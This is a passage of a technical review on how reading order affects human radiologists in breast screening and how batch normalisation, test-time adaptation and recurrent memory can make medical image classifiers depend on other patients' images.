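The two English readers normally follow the same order, so any loss of vigilance would leave both least alert for the same women's mammograms. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether the readers would find more cancers if one of them read in reverse order.

The CO-OPS trial ran for a year at each of 46 English screening centres, with 360 qualified readers. Just before a reader opened a batch, the software randomly assigned it to one of four arrangements: both readers forward, both in reverse, or one of each in either combination. The researchers included the arrangement with both in reverse so that a reader who saw a reversed list could not tell which group the batch was in. The analysis covered 1,194,147 women in 37,688 batches, with a median of 35 women per batch.

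| | Opposite orders | Same order | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 596,642 | 597,505 | |
| Cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

None of the differences is significant. The researchers designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, and the interval for cancer detection excludes an increase that large. They also found no effect in women under 53, in the first and last five cases of each batch, where reversal should have mattered most, or in the first batch of the day, where fatigue from earlier batches could not mask an effect.

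Two features of the trial could have diluted a small effect. Cases from 13% of the women in the opposite-order group were not read as assigned, mostly because readers departed from the list or opened cases by barcode. In 30 of the 46 centres, the workflow software also let the second reader see the first reader's decision, but cancer detection and recall were just as similar between the groups at the 16 centres where the software hid it.

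In an exploratory analysis of the first reader alone, the recall rate fell from 6.4% of women in position 1 to 4.6% in position 40, and kept falling until about position 60. The cancer detection rate barely changed. The odds of detecting a cancer at position 40 were 0.987 times those at position 1 (interval 0.929 to 1.048).

This is an order effect in readers' decisions on their own patients, which the laboratory studies of serial dependence could not show. Differences between the women are unlikely to explain most of the fall in recalls, because half the batches ran in reverse order, so a woman near the start of a batch would have been near the end if it had run the other way. They may explain some of it, because only long batches have a 60th case, and the women in long batches may differ from those in short ones. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of recall fell by 17% over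 40 cases, and by 11% after adjustment for age and previous screening.

Recalls fell by 28% in the raw figures, while cancer detection fell by about 1%. Lapses of attention do not fit this pattern. A higher threshold for recall and adaptation both fit better. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that if readers start out recalling women with minimal signs of cancer, a stricter threshold could reduce false alarms while missing few additional cancers. The interval for the change in detection includes a fall of up to 7%, so the trial does not rule out additional missed cancers.

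The researchers were surprised to find no loss of vigilance, since laboratory psychologists have reported it many times. They considered that specialists may be less prone to it and that laboratory conditions may create it. Short sessions are a less convincing explanation, because the decline is usually complete within 25 to 35 minutes and a batch of 40 takes 20 to 30. They concluded that batches of up to 60 are probably beneficial.

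Reversing one reader's order changed nothing overall, even if single readers recall fewer women as they go. The researchers suggest that different readers pick out different women for the extra recalls at the start. Reversal would then spread the recalls more evenly along the list without altering the total. A woman's place in the list could still affect whether she is recalled.

### Why reversal says little about the preceding case

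The trial tested for a gradual change in reading over the batch, but it was a poor test of whether one woman's mammogram affects the reading of the next.

Suppose that each reader would recall a particular woman with probability *p* on average, that the preceding case raises or lowers this probability by *δ* equally often, and that the readers otherwise judge independently. If both read in the same order, they have the same preceding case, so their probabilities move together and their average chance of disagreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*) − 2*δ*². If they read in opposite orders, they have different preceding cases, and the average chance is 2*p*(1 − *p*).

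Reversal therefore raises disagreement by 2*δ*² and does not change each reader's average number of recalls. The trial's interval includes increases in disagreement of up to 0.02 percentage points, or 0.0002. Setting 2*δ*² equal to this gives *δ* = 0.01. The result is therefore compatible with the preceding case shifting every woman's chance of recall by one percentage point, when the average for a single reader is around 5%. It is equally compatible with a shift of ten points for one woman in a hundred and none for the rest, which is closer to what we would expect if only doubtful mammograms are susceptible.

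The trial software recorded the time of each decision, so researchers could in principle use the data to test whether the decision to recall a woman depends on the previous woman screened. The 2016 paper does not include that analysis.

### Tomosynthesis and a faster change

Abbey, Bandos and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading of Breast Cancer Screening*, found a steeper decline in false alarms with digital breast tomosynthesis. This technique reconstructs the breast as a stack of thin slices and takes minutes rather than seconds to read. They analysed 121,652 routine screening examinations from 2018 and 2019, read by 15 radiologists and including 1,081 cancers. They defined a batch as a run of examinations read by one radiologist with gaps of ten minutes or less. Pathology results or imaging after a year established who had cancer.

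The false-positive rate averaged 15.5% at the first examination in a batch and 10.5% after three. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between these points (82.6% and 84.2%, p = 0.15). In longer batches, the average reading time for a woman without cancer fell from 2.8 to 2.2 minutes.

The women at the start of a batch are not a random sample, and some radiologists recall more women than others do. The researchers therefore fitted mixed-effects models, which give each radiologist a separate baseline, and adjusted for sampling bias and for the patient's age, breast density, day of the week and time of day. After adjustment, the false-positive rate fell from 11.5% to 9.4% over the batch, and the reading time from 3.2 to 2.7 minutes. Both changes remained highly significant, but the adjusted fall in false positives was less than half the raw fall.

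Three examinations take under ten minutes, which is early for vigilance to decline. Abbey and colleagues consider their results consistent with adaptation. Iima and Satake point out in an editorial, summarised in AuntMinnie's *Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost*, that the radiologists could instead have been calibrating their threshold.

Signal detection theory gives a rough way to tell a threshold shift from adaptation. If a threshold shift alone had cut false positives from 11.5% to 9.4%, sensitivity should have dropped from 82.6% to about 79.5%. The observed sensitivity was slightly higher, which favours adaptation. But the evidence is weak, because one percentage point of sensitivity is only about 11 of the 1,081 cancers, and the comparison combines adjusted false-positive rates with unadjusted sensitivities.

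### Norwegian readings and a moving threshold

The largest data set points more toward a change in the threshold. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists in the Norwegian programme from 2012 to 2018. They counted a reading as positive if the radiologist gave any score above "negative". Such a score sends the examination to a consensus meeting rather than straight to recall.

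Radiologists correctly flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions of a batch, but only 3.8 per 1,000 beyond position 66. The researchers attributed this to radiographers or first readers passing on word of suspicious cases, which were then read early. That would lower the recall rate over the batch even if the reader did not change, so they left the first three positions out of their models. The initial fall that Abbey and colleagues report happens entirely within a similar stretch of early cases, where this problem is most likely to arise, though their adjustments may have dealt with it.

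The Norwegian models, which also adjust for time of day and weekday, give these estimates. The reading times are medians from the raw data.

| Position in batch | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 94.8% | 35 seconds |
| 60 | 87.7% | 95.2% | 27 seconds |
| 150 | 85.9% | 95.9% | 23 seconds |

These figures give a *d′* of about 2.8 at all three positions. By this measure, the radiologists separated cancer from normal tissue equally well throughout and only became more reluctant to flag anything. Lapses alone would not produce this pattern, because between positions 10 and 150 the share of healthy women flagged fell by about a fifth, while sensitivity fell by only 3%.

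A run of normal mammograms might raise the threshold by lowering the reader's expectation that the next one will show cancer. Backmann and colleagues call this a prevalence effect, and suggest that reading the suspicious cases early would make it stronger by leaving fewer cancers for later. Faster reading seems to contribute less. They estimated that it accounted for 17% of the effect of position on correct positive readings.

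The absolute sensitivities are too high because the study counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, which leaves out cancers that both overlooked. The result does not contradict CO-OPS, though, because the modelled loss of sensitivity between positions 10 and 40 is 0.6 percentage points, well within the range compatible with the English data.

Abbey, Webster and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential reading effects in Dutch screening mammography*, had ten radiologists give a suspicion score to each of 3,510 screening cases alongside their usual report. Both the scores and the reading times fell as the batch went on. Readers who changed only their threshold for recall could have kept giving the same scores, so the lower scores suggest that the images seemed less suspicious later in the batch. This evidence is not conclusive, because people may also change how they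 use a rating scale over time.

### Batch reading against interrupted reading

If readers improve as they work through a batch, interruptions should worsen their performance. *Batch Reading and Interrupted Interpretation of Digital Screening Mammograms* (2021) compared batch and interrupted reading in records from January 2015 to June 2017.

| | Examinations | Recall rate | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
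| Mammograms, batch | 9,832 | 9.98% | 4.27 |
| Mammograms, interrupted | 49,496 | 11.3% | 4.44 |
| With tomosynthesis, batch | 7,075 | 6.98% | 5.37 |
| With tomosynthesis, interrupted | 24,380 | 8.30% | 5.41 |

Recall was lower with batch reading for both techniques (p < 0.001). The study found no significant difference in cancer detection, the share of recalled women who had cancer, or the share of biopsies that found cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an earlier observational study that also found lower recall and unchanged detection.

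The null results for cancer are weaker evidence than they appear. The rates imply only about 42 cancers among the batch-read mammograms and 38 among the batch-read tomosynthesis examinations, so batch reading could have missed several more cancers without the study detecting a difference. The study also did not randomise the examinations, so the lower recall rate could partly reflect radiologists reading in batches on quiet days or at sites with different patients.

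Laboratory experiments give some reason for caution about long reading sessions. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes a review of reading experiments in which the three with the longest sessions showed lower sensitivity or higher specificity as they went on. Backmann and colleagues report that these sessions used sets of 60 to 100 X-rays or CT scans, and that the effect did not appear in sequences of 27 to 50 mammograms. The sets contained far more disease than a normal reading list, so readers may have been adjusting to the experiment. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a training study for a rapid form of breast MRI, accuracy tended to worsen after 50 scans in one batch. Participants chose their own batch sizes, so it is difficult to say whether long batches caused the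 decline.

### Fatigue and the time of day

Readers can feel more tired without reading less accurately. In *Take a break*, 45 mammography readers from six British hospitals read 40 tomosynthesis cases in just under two hours while a device tracked their eyes. The 24 who worked straight through reported more fatigue than the 21 who took a break (44% against 33%). They also blinked for longer (an average of 296 milliseconds against 286), and their signs of fatigue increased during the session, unlike those of the group with a break. But the break made no difference to diagnostic accuracy. The readers averaged ten years of screening experience, so the result may not apply to newer readers.

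A study by Bernstein, Baird and Lourenco, reported in Imaging Technology News (2022), suggests that the effect of time of day on recall depends on the radiologist's experience. They used more than 40,000 tomosynthesis examinations and 57,000 mammograms from 12 offices in Rhode Island. Among radiologists with five years' experience or less, the odds of recall on tomosynthesis rose by 11.5% with every hour of the day. At that rate, the odds would nearly double in six hours. The researchers found no evidence of a rise among more experienced radiologists with either technique.

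This is the opposite of the change within a batch, where recall falls. A newer radiologist might therefore recall fewer patients as each batch goes on, but more in the afternoon than in the morning. Backmann and colleagues cite a Norwegian study that found a different pattern, in which sensitivity fell and specificity rose over the day. The Rhode Island researchers attribute their result to fatigue, but they recorded only the time of day and did not measure tiredness. Lourenco suggests that experienced readers tire less because they rely more on quick, effortless judgment, but this is conjecture.

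### Exposure to dense and fatty tissue

The evidence for adaptation comes from experiments that varied what people had just viewed. Breast tissue ranges from fatty, which looks streaked on a mammogram, to dense, which looks cloudy. Dense tissue can hide a lesion and is associated with a higher risk of cancer, so density ratings matter clinically.

Kompaniez, Abbey and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptation Aftereffects in the Perception of Radiological Images*, cut small squares from normal mammograms at the dense and fatty extremes and gave them all the same average brightness and contrast. They then blended pairs of dense and fatty squares in 101 steps. In the main experiment, an observer looked at a central cross for 60 seconds with a dense texture on one side and a fatty one on the other. Two blends then replaced the textures for 250 milliseconds, and the observer judged whether one was too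 dense or too fatty to match the other. A program adjusted the blends after each answer until they looked equal. Between tests, the observer saw the original textures for four more seconds.

After observers viewed a mammogram of dense tissue for a minute, an intermediate blend of dense and fatty tissue looked fattier than it was, and after they viewed fatty tissue, it looked denser. The effect also occurred after they viewed a series of different mammograms of the same type, so it was a response to the texture rather than to one particular image. Fatty tissue produced a stronger shift than dense tissue. The textures that observers had been viewing also came to look less extreme.

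Only six people took part, including two of the paper's authors, and some experiments used just two participants. None of the six was a radiologist. Because the observers could only compare two images and did not know the clinical rating scale, the study cannot show whether the shift is large enough to change a density rating.

Kompaniez-Dunigan, Abbey and colleagues (2018), in *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images*, found the same kind of aftereffect for blur, again in people without medical training. Mammograms contain less fine detail than everyday scenes, and after people had looked at them for a minute, a sharper image looked too sharp. The paper also describes an earlier experiment, more relevant to screening, in which people searched mammograms for blurred spots that simulated lesions. They found the spots faster if they had first adapted to the same type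 of tissue, dense or fatty. Adapting to the other type gave no such advantage. This is the best evidence that adaptation could help a reader and not only distort how tissue looks, though a blurred spot is a much simpler target than most cancers.

### Attraction or repulsion

Differences in method could explain why the adaptation experiments found repulsion and the serial dependence experiments found attraction. Manassi and colleagues showed each lesion for only 500 milliseconds and had radiologists reproduce it from memory. The adaptation experiments used 60 seconds of exposure with regular top-ups, and people compared textures that were still in view or had just disappeared. Similarity also seems to affect the two differently. Attraction fades when two lesions are very unlike, but repulsion came from textures at the extremes of the scale and affected how people saw blends well away from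 those extremes.

No one has tested the same radiologists on the same mammograms with exposures ranging from half a second to a minute, so any account of which effect prevails in a reading room is conjecture. Both may plausibly occur at once, in different features of the image. A screening reader views one woman's breast tissue for about half a minute but looks directly at any one lesion for much less time. The next woman's tissue might then look less like the previous woman's than it really is, while a lesion in it might look more like the last lesion. Tomosynthesis takes two to three minutes per woman, so it should favour the first effect, adaptation, more than ordinary mammography does.

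The mix of breast densities on the list should matter too. If dense and fatty breasts alternate, the reader's visual system may adapt to a density near the average, and each mammogram would then have little effect on how the next one looks. A run of fatty breasts could make an average one look denser than it is. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2024) followed the same reasoning when they tested lists sorted by characteristics such as density in *Enhancing Radiologist Reading Performance by Ordering Screening Mammograms*. How long the effect lasts is also unknown. In the experiments with dense and fatty tissue, the test images followed the exposure by a tenth of a second, but a radiologist may need several seconds to close one woman's file and open the next.

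## Image classifiers whose answer depends on other images

Classifiers don't tire or adapt to dense tissue, and other patients' images can't affect a stateless classifier's score *g*(*x*; *θ*), which depends only on the current image *x* and the fixed weights *θ*. If someone shuffles a list so that the seventh image comes first, that image's score is still *g*(*x*₇; *θ*), and the other images keep their scores too. With a fixed threshold, the decisions don't change either, so even a poor stateless classifier makes the same mistakes in any order.

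For a patient's result not to depend on other patients, every step between the pixels and the decision must be held constant, not only the network. The result will depend on who else came in that day if the program adjusts brightness to the day's average or flags the highest-scoring tenth of each day's patients.

This argument can be tested using experiments on models that change during use, since these often include an unchanging model for comparison. In *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026) ran streams of 15,000 small tissue images from each of five hospitals through several networks. The networks that did not adapt gave numerically identical scores before and after the stream.

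The argument fails if anything from another image enters the calculation. This can happen through rounding, normalisation by the current compute batch, updates to the model during use, or a memory that persists from one image to the next.

### Rounding in batched computation

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In single precision, a common 32-bit number format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding 2 once gives 16,777,218. A network adds up millions of products for each image, and for speed the software may group them differently in a compute batch of eight than in a batch of four. If a list of 20 images is processed in eights, the last four form a smaller batch, and their scores may differ in the final digits from what they would have been earlier in the list.

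The differences are usually tiny. If regrouping moved a score by one millionth, and 1% of patients had scores spread evenly within 0.01 of the threshold on either side, about one patient in two million would cross the threshold. These figures are illustrative, and the 16-bit formats that speed up large models can produce rounding errors thousands of times larger. Bahumanya and colleagues report identical scores, but they compared the same sample of images before and after the stream and did not vary the grouping, so their result doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

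Only the size of the compute batch, or an image's position in it, affects how the software groups the sums, so the content of neighbouring images does not normally affect rounding.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation can have a much larger effect, and it does depend on what the other images show. The layer rescales each feature, meaning each of the pattern maps inside the network, so that its values have a standard centre and spread. For a feature value *x*, the output is

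*y* = *γ*(*x* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + *ε*) + *β*.

Here *μ* and *σ*² are the feature's mean and variance over every position in every image of the compute batch, *γ* and *β* are numbers learned in training, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Take *γ* = 1 and *β* = 0, ignore *ε*, and suppose that the program calls an image abnormal if *y* is above 0. A patient's image has a feature value of 6. In a compute batch with mean 4 and standard deviation 2, the result is

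(6 − 4) / 2 = 1.0,

and the program calls the image abnormal. In a compute batch with mean 7 and standard deviation 2, the result is

(6 − 7) / 2 = −0.5,

and the program calls the same image normal. Nothing about the patient or the weights has changed.

If the feature tends to be high in diseased tissue, the batch with a mean of 7 probably includes several sick patients, and this patient looks healthy by comparison. The shift is away from the other images in the batch, as in human adaptation and unlike in serial dependence. But a real network has many such layers and features, so the final score could move either way.

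Shuffling a list of images affects the normalised values because it changes which patients share a compute batch. The order within a batch doesn't affect its mean or variance. If the feature's standard deviation between images is 2, the mean of eight randomly chosen images has a standard deviation of 2/√8, or about 0.7, which typically moves the normalised value by about 0.35. With 200 images, it moves by only about 0.07. The shifts are larger with sorted lists because each batch is no longer a random sample.

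The usual solution is to keep a running average of the batch means and variances during training, and to use these averages for every image once the classifier is finished. If the stored mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, the patient's feature value of 6 always becomes (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, note that this makes a prediction independent of the rest of the batch. With stored values, the layer only multiplies each feature by one constant and adds another, as *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (2026) points out.

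Programmers choose between batch and stored values with a software setting, usually called training mode and evaluation mode. A classifier left in training mode can therefore depend on the other images in its batch, even though its weights never change. *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization* (2025) reports that a network outlining structures in large biological images gave different outputs in the two modes for the same images, mostly in areas where the network was uncertain.

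In that study, however, stored values worked badly on images of organoids (small lab-grown tissues) because the running average had not come to represent the whole data set. Switching to training mode restored performance but created mismatches between neighbouring tiles, the pieces the researchers had cut each large image into.

### Why anyone would use the current batch

Some researchers deliberately use the current batch's statistics to correct for a new scanner. Suppose the new scanner adds 2 to the feature in every patient. The patient whose value was 6 now has 8, and the stored values turn this into 1.5 instead of 0.5. If the batch mean has also risen by 2, from 5 to 7, the batch statistics give (8 − 7) / 2 = 0.5, which matches what the rest of the network was trained on. But a mean of 7 could also come from the old scanner and a run of sick patients. The layer cannot distinguish these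 causes, so it removes some of the evidence of disease along with the scanner's effect.

Nado and colleagues found that using statistics from the current batch considerably improved accuracy on photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. They used large, random batches of 100 images in one benchmark and 500 in another. Results were mixed on more natural differences between data sets, which are closer to what a hospital would face.

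In *TTN*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how much the benefit depends on batch size. The table gives error rates from their test on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted photographs of ten kinds of object.

| Images per compute batch | Stored values | Current batch |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18.3% | 14.5% |
| 64 | 18.3% | 15.0% |
| 16 | 18.3% | 17.1% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 26.3% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 35.7% |
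| 1 | 18.3% | 90.0% |

With ten classes, an error rate of 90% is no better than guessing. When a batch contains one image, the normalization layer subtracts each feature's average over that image, so a feature that is strong throughout the image looks the same as one that is weak throughout. A clinic that sends images to a classifier as patients arrive would often have batches of one or two, the sizes at which current-batch statistics reduce accuracy the most.

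Many newer networks avoid the problem because they don't use batch normalisation. Layer normalisation and group normalisation calculate the mean and variance from a single image, so other patients' images don't affect them. Transformers, the design behind most vision-language models, normally use layer normalisation.

### How test-time adaptation works

Test-time adaptation goes further than current-batch normalisation, because it can change the model for every later patient. Tent, one of the best-known methods, works as follows:

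1. The program starts with a trained network and receives a compute batch of images without diagnoses.
2. It normalises the features with the batch's own mean and variance.
3. It calculates each image's class probabilities and their entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, which is high when the network is unsure.
4. It adjusts *γ* and *β* slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy.
5. It keeps the adjusted values and processes the next batch with them.

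With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. The update lowers entropy, so it pushes the network to be more confident in the class it already rates as more likely. This helps if that class is usually correct, but the program has no diagnoses to check it against.

Write *θ*ₜ for the model after batch *B*ₜ, and *A* for the update procedure. Then

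*θ*ₜ = *A*(*θ*ₜ₋₁, *B*ₜ).

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) describes the same sequential dependence. The model that processes batch 50 depends on all 49 batches before it. If a hospital restarts the program from its original weights, the same patient may get a different answer.

A model with one adjustable number shows why order matters as well as content. Each image has a raw score *s*, to which the program adds an adjustable bias *b* that starts at zero. The probability of disease is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *s* + *b*, and the program calls the image abnormal if *z* is above zero. The slope of the entropy with respect to *b* is −*zp*(1 − *p*), so an update of step size 1 adds *zp*(1 − *p*) to *b*.

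Suppose patient A has a raw score of 1 and patient B has a raw score of −1. If A comes first, *b* rises to 0.197. B then has *z* = −0.803, and the second update lowers *b* to 0.025. If B comes first, the signs reverse and *b* ends at −0.025. A third patient with a raw score of 0.01 gets 0.035 if A came first and −0.015 if B did. The program therefore classifies the third patient as abnormal only if A came first, even though it processed the same two patients in both cases.

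The earlier patient has more influence here because the first update makes the other patient's score less extreme. Real programs take much smaller steps, but they may take thousands and adjust many numbers at once.

### Streams sorted by class or correlated in time

Early studies usually tested adaptation on shuffled images. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) showed how much shuffling inflated the methods' measured performance. It tested each method on the same kinds of corrupted photographs, processed in batches of 64, both in shuffled order and in an order where images of the same class tended to arrive together.

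| Method | Error, shuffled | Error, classes clustered |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Current-batch normalisation only | 21.6% | 73.4% |
| Tent | 18.8% | 76.4% |
| CoTTA | 17.8% | 75.5% |
| LAME | 44.1% | 36.2% |

CoTTA learns from a slowly changing average of its own earlier versions and occasionally restores randomly chosen weights to their original values. LAME adjusts only the network's output probabilities. The unadapted network has the same error rate in both columns, as expected.

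Gong and colleagues give two reasons for the damage. If most images in a batch belong to one class, the features they share are largely those of the class, and normalisation removes them. The entropy updates then push the model toward that class. Normalisation seems to have caused most of the harm, because the table shows an error of 73.4% even without entropy updates.

Naturally ordered data caused similar problems. On consecutive frames from a car driving in artificial rain, the unadapted network misclassified 12.3% of objects, compared with 39.6% for Tent. *ADVMEM* (2025) also reports significant weaknesses in existing methods on videos that follow one object from frame to frame.

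But sorting does not always reduce accuracy. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) tested two networks that normalise each image separately on corrupted photographs from 1,000 classes. It compared the ordinary setting with an extreme one in which a single class dominated each batch. The table gives the accuracy.

| Network and method | Ordinary stream | One class at a time |
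|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, no adaptation | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Convolutional, Tent | 32.2% | 30.3% |
| Convolutional, ROID | 46.8% | 2.7% |
| Transformer, no adaptation | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Transformer, Tent | 51.9% | 53.0% |
| Transformer, ROID | 64.6% | 86.4% |

Tent hardly changed, which fits the idea that batch normalisation caused most of its failure in the earlier experiment. ROID, which also corrects for how common each class seems to be, failed almost completely with one network and improved greatly with the other. The improvement probably came from the order itself, since neighbouring images of the same class help to classify the current one, just as an earlier lesion helps a human reader when successive cases are related.

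That accuracy of 86.4% would be a misleading guide to the method's performance in a hospital. In a benchmark stream sorted by class, nearby images help predict an image's class. A method that uses this information could do much worse on a shuffled list of unrelated patients.

### Medical images from one hospital or scanner

Nielen and colleagues also tested adaptation on medical images, including patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals that differ in staining and scanners. They trained a network on one hospital's patches and then adapted it to another's. They held out a fifth of the new hospital's patches from the adaptation and used them to compare the network before and after. The table gives the share of these held-out patches that a network trained on hospital 2 classified as normal.

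| New hospital | Truly normal | Called normal before adaptation | Called normal after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

Adaptation helped at hospital 4, but at hospital 5 the network stopped finding any tumours. The compared patches were the same before and after, so their labels changed only because of unrelated images the program had processed in between. The effect is clear, but it was shown in a research network.

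Nielen and colleagues attribute the collapse to a feedback loop. At hospital 5, the differences in staining and equipment had already moved many tumour patches to the "normal" side of the decision boundary. Entropy updates made the network more confident about these patches and moved uncertain ones to the same side. Each update therefore started from predictions that were more skewed towards "normal".

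Across all hospital pairs, Tent raised the convolutional network's average balanced accuracy (here, the mean of sensitivity and specificity) from 87.4% to 87.9%, but on a substantial share of pairs the accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance. The researchers' own method, which weights each predicted class equally in its updates, had no such collapses and averaged 96.5%. However, about half the patches at hospitals 4 and 5 contained tumour. In a screening list where fewer than 1 in 100 people have cancer, this method would give a handful of positive predictions, most of them false, as much influence as all the negative ones.

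Bahumanya and colleagues used tissue from the same five hospitals, one hospital at a time, and a separate set of bowel-tissue images. In 2,958 runs of 16 adaptation methods and an unadapted control, most methods changed accuracy little. Tent changed the AUC by only 0.001 on average. These results may differ from the collapses above partly because of the measure, since a network can call every patch normal and still have a high AUC. The studies also used different training data and sets of networks.

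They also compared heat maps of the image areas that influenced each answer, using an index where 1 means no change. The two convolutional networks averaged 0.81 and 0.90, while the transformers stayed above 0.99. The convolutional networks were more affected because adaptation changed layers throughout them but only a small part of the transformers. In 54 runs, AUC, the standard accuracy check, moved by less than 0.02, but the predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes clearly less well. A clinic with a fixed threshold could then call back different patients.

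Each hospital's stream in this benchmark had a fixed order, so the results do not show the effect of a different order. The most relevant study of a scanner sequence, *When Online Adaptation Hurts* (Huang, 2026), has the same limitation. It tested a network that outlines parts of the heart on MRI. The network learned from Siemens images and then processed images from Philips, GE and Canon scanners, in that order. The scores below are Dice scores, which measure the overlap between the predicted and true outlines on a scale from 0 to 1.

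| | Philips | GE | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.791 | 0.751 | 0.727 |
| CoTTA | 0.788 | 0.716 | 0.640 |
| Tent | 0.732 | 0.742 | 0.761 |

All five adaptation methods scored below the unadapted network on average. CoTTA fell further behind with each new scanner, as one would expect if errors accumulated, but Tent started behind and finished ahead. Huang did not test the scanners in another order, so these trends could come from position in the stream or from the scanners themselves. The evidence is also weak because Huang gives no uncertainty intervals, did not record the random seeds and describes the paper as a research draft.

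A single chest X-ray can show several diseases. *Leveraging Pathology Co-occurrence for Test-Time Adaptation in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's predictions to estimate which diseases tend to occur together, then gives less weight to images that do not fit the pattern. It reports consistent improvements over existing methods. But because the pattern comes from predictions for other patients, those patients have another way to influence the model. An image showing an unusual combination of diseases might get more or less weight depending on which other patients were in the stream.

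Adapting to one patient at a time would avoid these influences, provided the program returns to its original weights afterwards. In *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training*, Joshi, Osuala and colleagues (2025) describe a method they developed that adapts to a single breast MRI scan. They argue that clinics often need a result for one patient immediately and cannot collect a large set of new scans first.

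It is unclear how far these results generalise. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), which is about outlining structures in medical images, notes that most existing studies show benefits only for one type of image, one task or one centre.

### Recurrent networks and the previous frame

A recurrent network carries information from one input to the next, even when its weights are fixed, in an internal state, which is a set of numbers that it updates with each input. In *Serial Dependence Emerges from Optimizing Vision for Noise Robustness*, Higashi, Sugihara and Tanaka (2026) asked whether such a network would develop a human-like bias toward the previous image if they trained it only to remove noise from video.

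The network had three parts. A convolutional encoder turned each small greyscale frame into features, a memory unit combined these with its state, and a decoder produced a cleaned frame. In simplified form, the memory's update is

new state = (1 − *u*) × old state + *u* × candidate,

where the candidate comes from the current features and the old state. The network calculates *u*, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each part of the state. A small *u* keeps the past, and a large *u* replaces it.

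The researchers trained six networks on first-person videos of everyday activities. They added a different level of random noise for each network, with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Training minimised the average squared difference between the cleaned frame and the original, an objective that did not reward biasing the output toward earlier frames.

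They then froze the weights and showed each network 500 sequences of five striped patches with random orientations. They estimated the orientation in the last cleaned frame by comparing the frame with template patches at every whole degree. They measured the pull as the peak of a curve fitted to the errors, much as in the experiments with people.

The network trained without noise had no significant pull (0.03 degrees, p = 0.76). All the networks trained with noise had a significant pull, which rose steadily from 0.51 degrees at the lowest noise level to 2.90 degrees at the highest. Their pull was greatest when successive patches differed by about 14 to 20 degrees. The networks also shifted the position of a dot toward that of the previous dot, most strongly when the two were close together.

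The growth with noise fits the earlier calculation of the best weight to give past input. The networks had learned from ordinary video, in which one frame usually resembles the next, and they still relied on past input when the test patches were random.

Higashi and colleagues measured how much memory helped with video by comparing the networks' normal output with their output after setting the state to zero. At a noise level of 0.3, the average squared error was 0.0052 with memory and 0.0060 without. The difference grew with the noise, reaching about 0.0018 at the highest level. This comparison probably overstates the value of memory, because the networks had learned to rely on their state. A network trained without memory might have done better than these networks did with their state set to zero.

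They also trained 100 networks at the 0.3 noise level, each on a different selection of videos, and compared them with people who had reproduced the orientation of striped patches.

| Pull toward the patch | 100 networks | 20 people in a public data set |
|---|---|---|
| One back | 1.81° | 1.75° |
| Two back | 0.41° | 0.25° |
| Three back | 0.18° | 0.16° |

The researchers regard the agreement as strong evidence that serial dependence results from coping with noise. The networks' pull ranged from 0.51 to 2.90 degrees depending on the training noise, so some noise level would have matched the human figure. The match in size is therefore weaker evidence than the decline over successive patches and the dependence on similarity. A second group of 83 people matched the networks less well, with a pull of 2.12 degrees from two patches back even after a correction for correlated responses.

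These networks removed noise from small everyday videos. They processed no medical images and made no yes-or-no decisions. The study shows that a network with frozen weights can acquire serial dependence without anyone intending it, but not that a medical video model has done so. Medical noise could also have different effects, since Higashi and colleagues tested only independent noise and ultrasound speckle has more structure.

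### Endoscopy and ultrasound video

Remembering earlier frames can help a program analyse medical video because successive frames usually show the same patient and often the same tissue. During a colonoscopy, fluid or a fold may hide a polyp for a few frames. A program that analyses each frame separately could lose the polyp and raise a second alert when it reappears. A program with memory could use the earlier frames to keep track of it. In ultrasound, combining frames can reduce speckle, and some findings, such as how strongly the heart contracts, require more than one frame.

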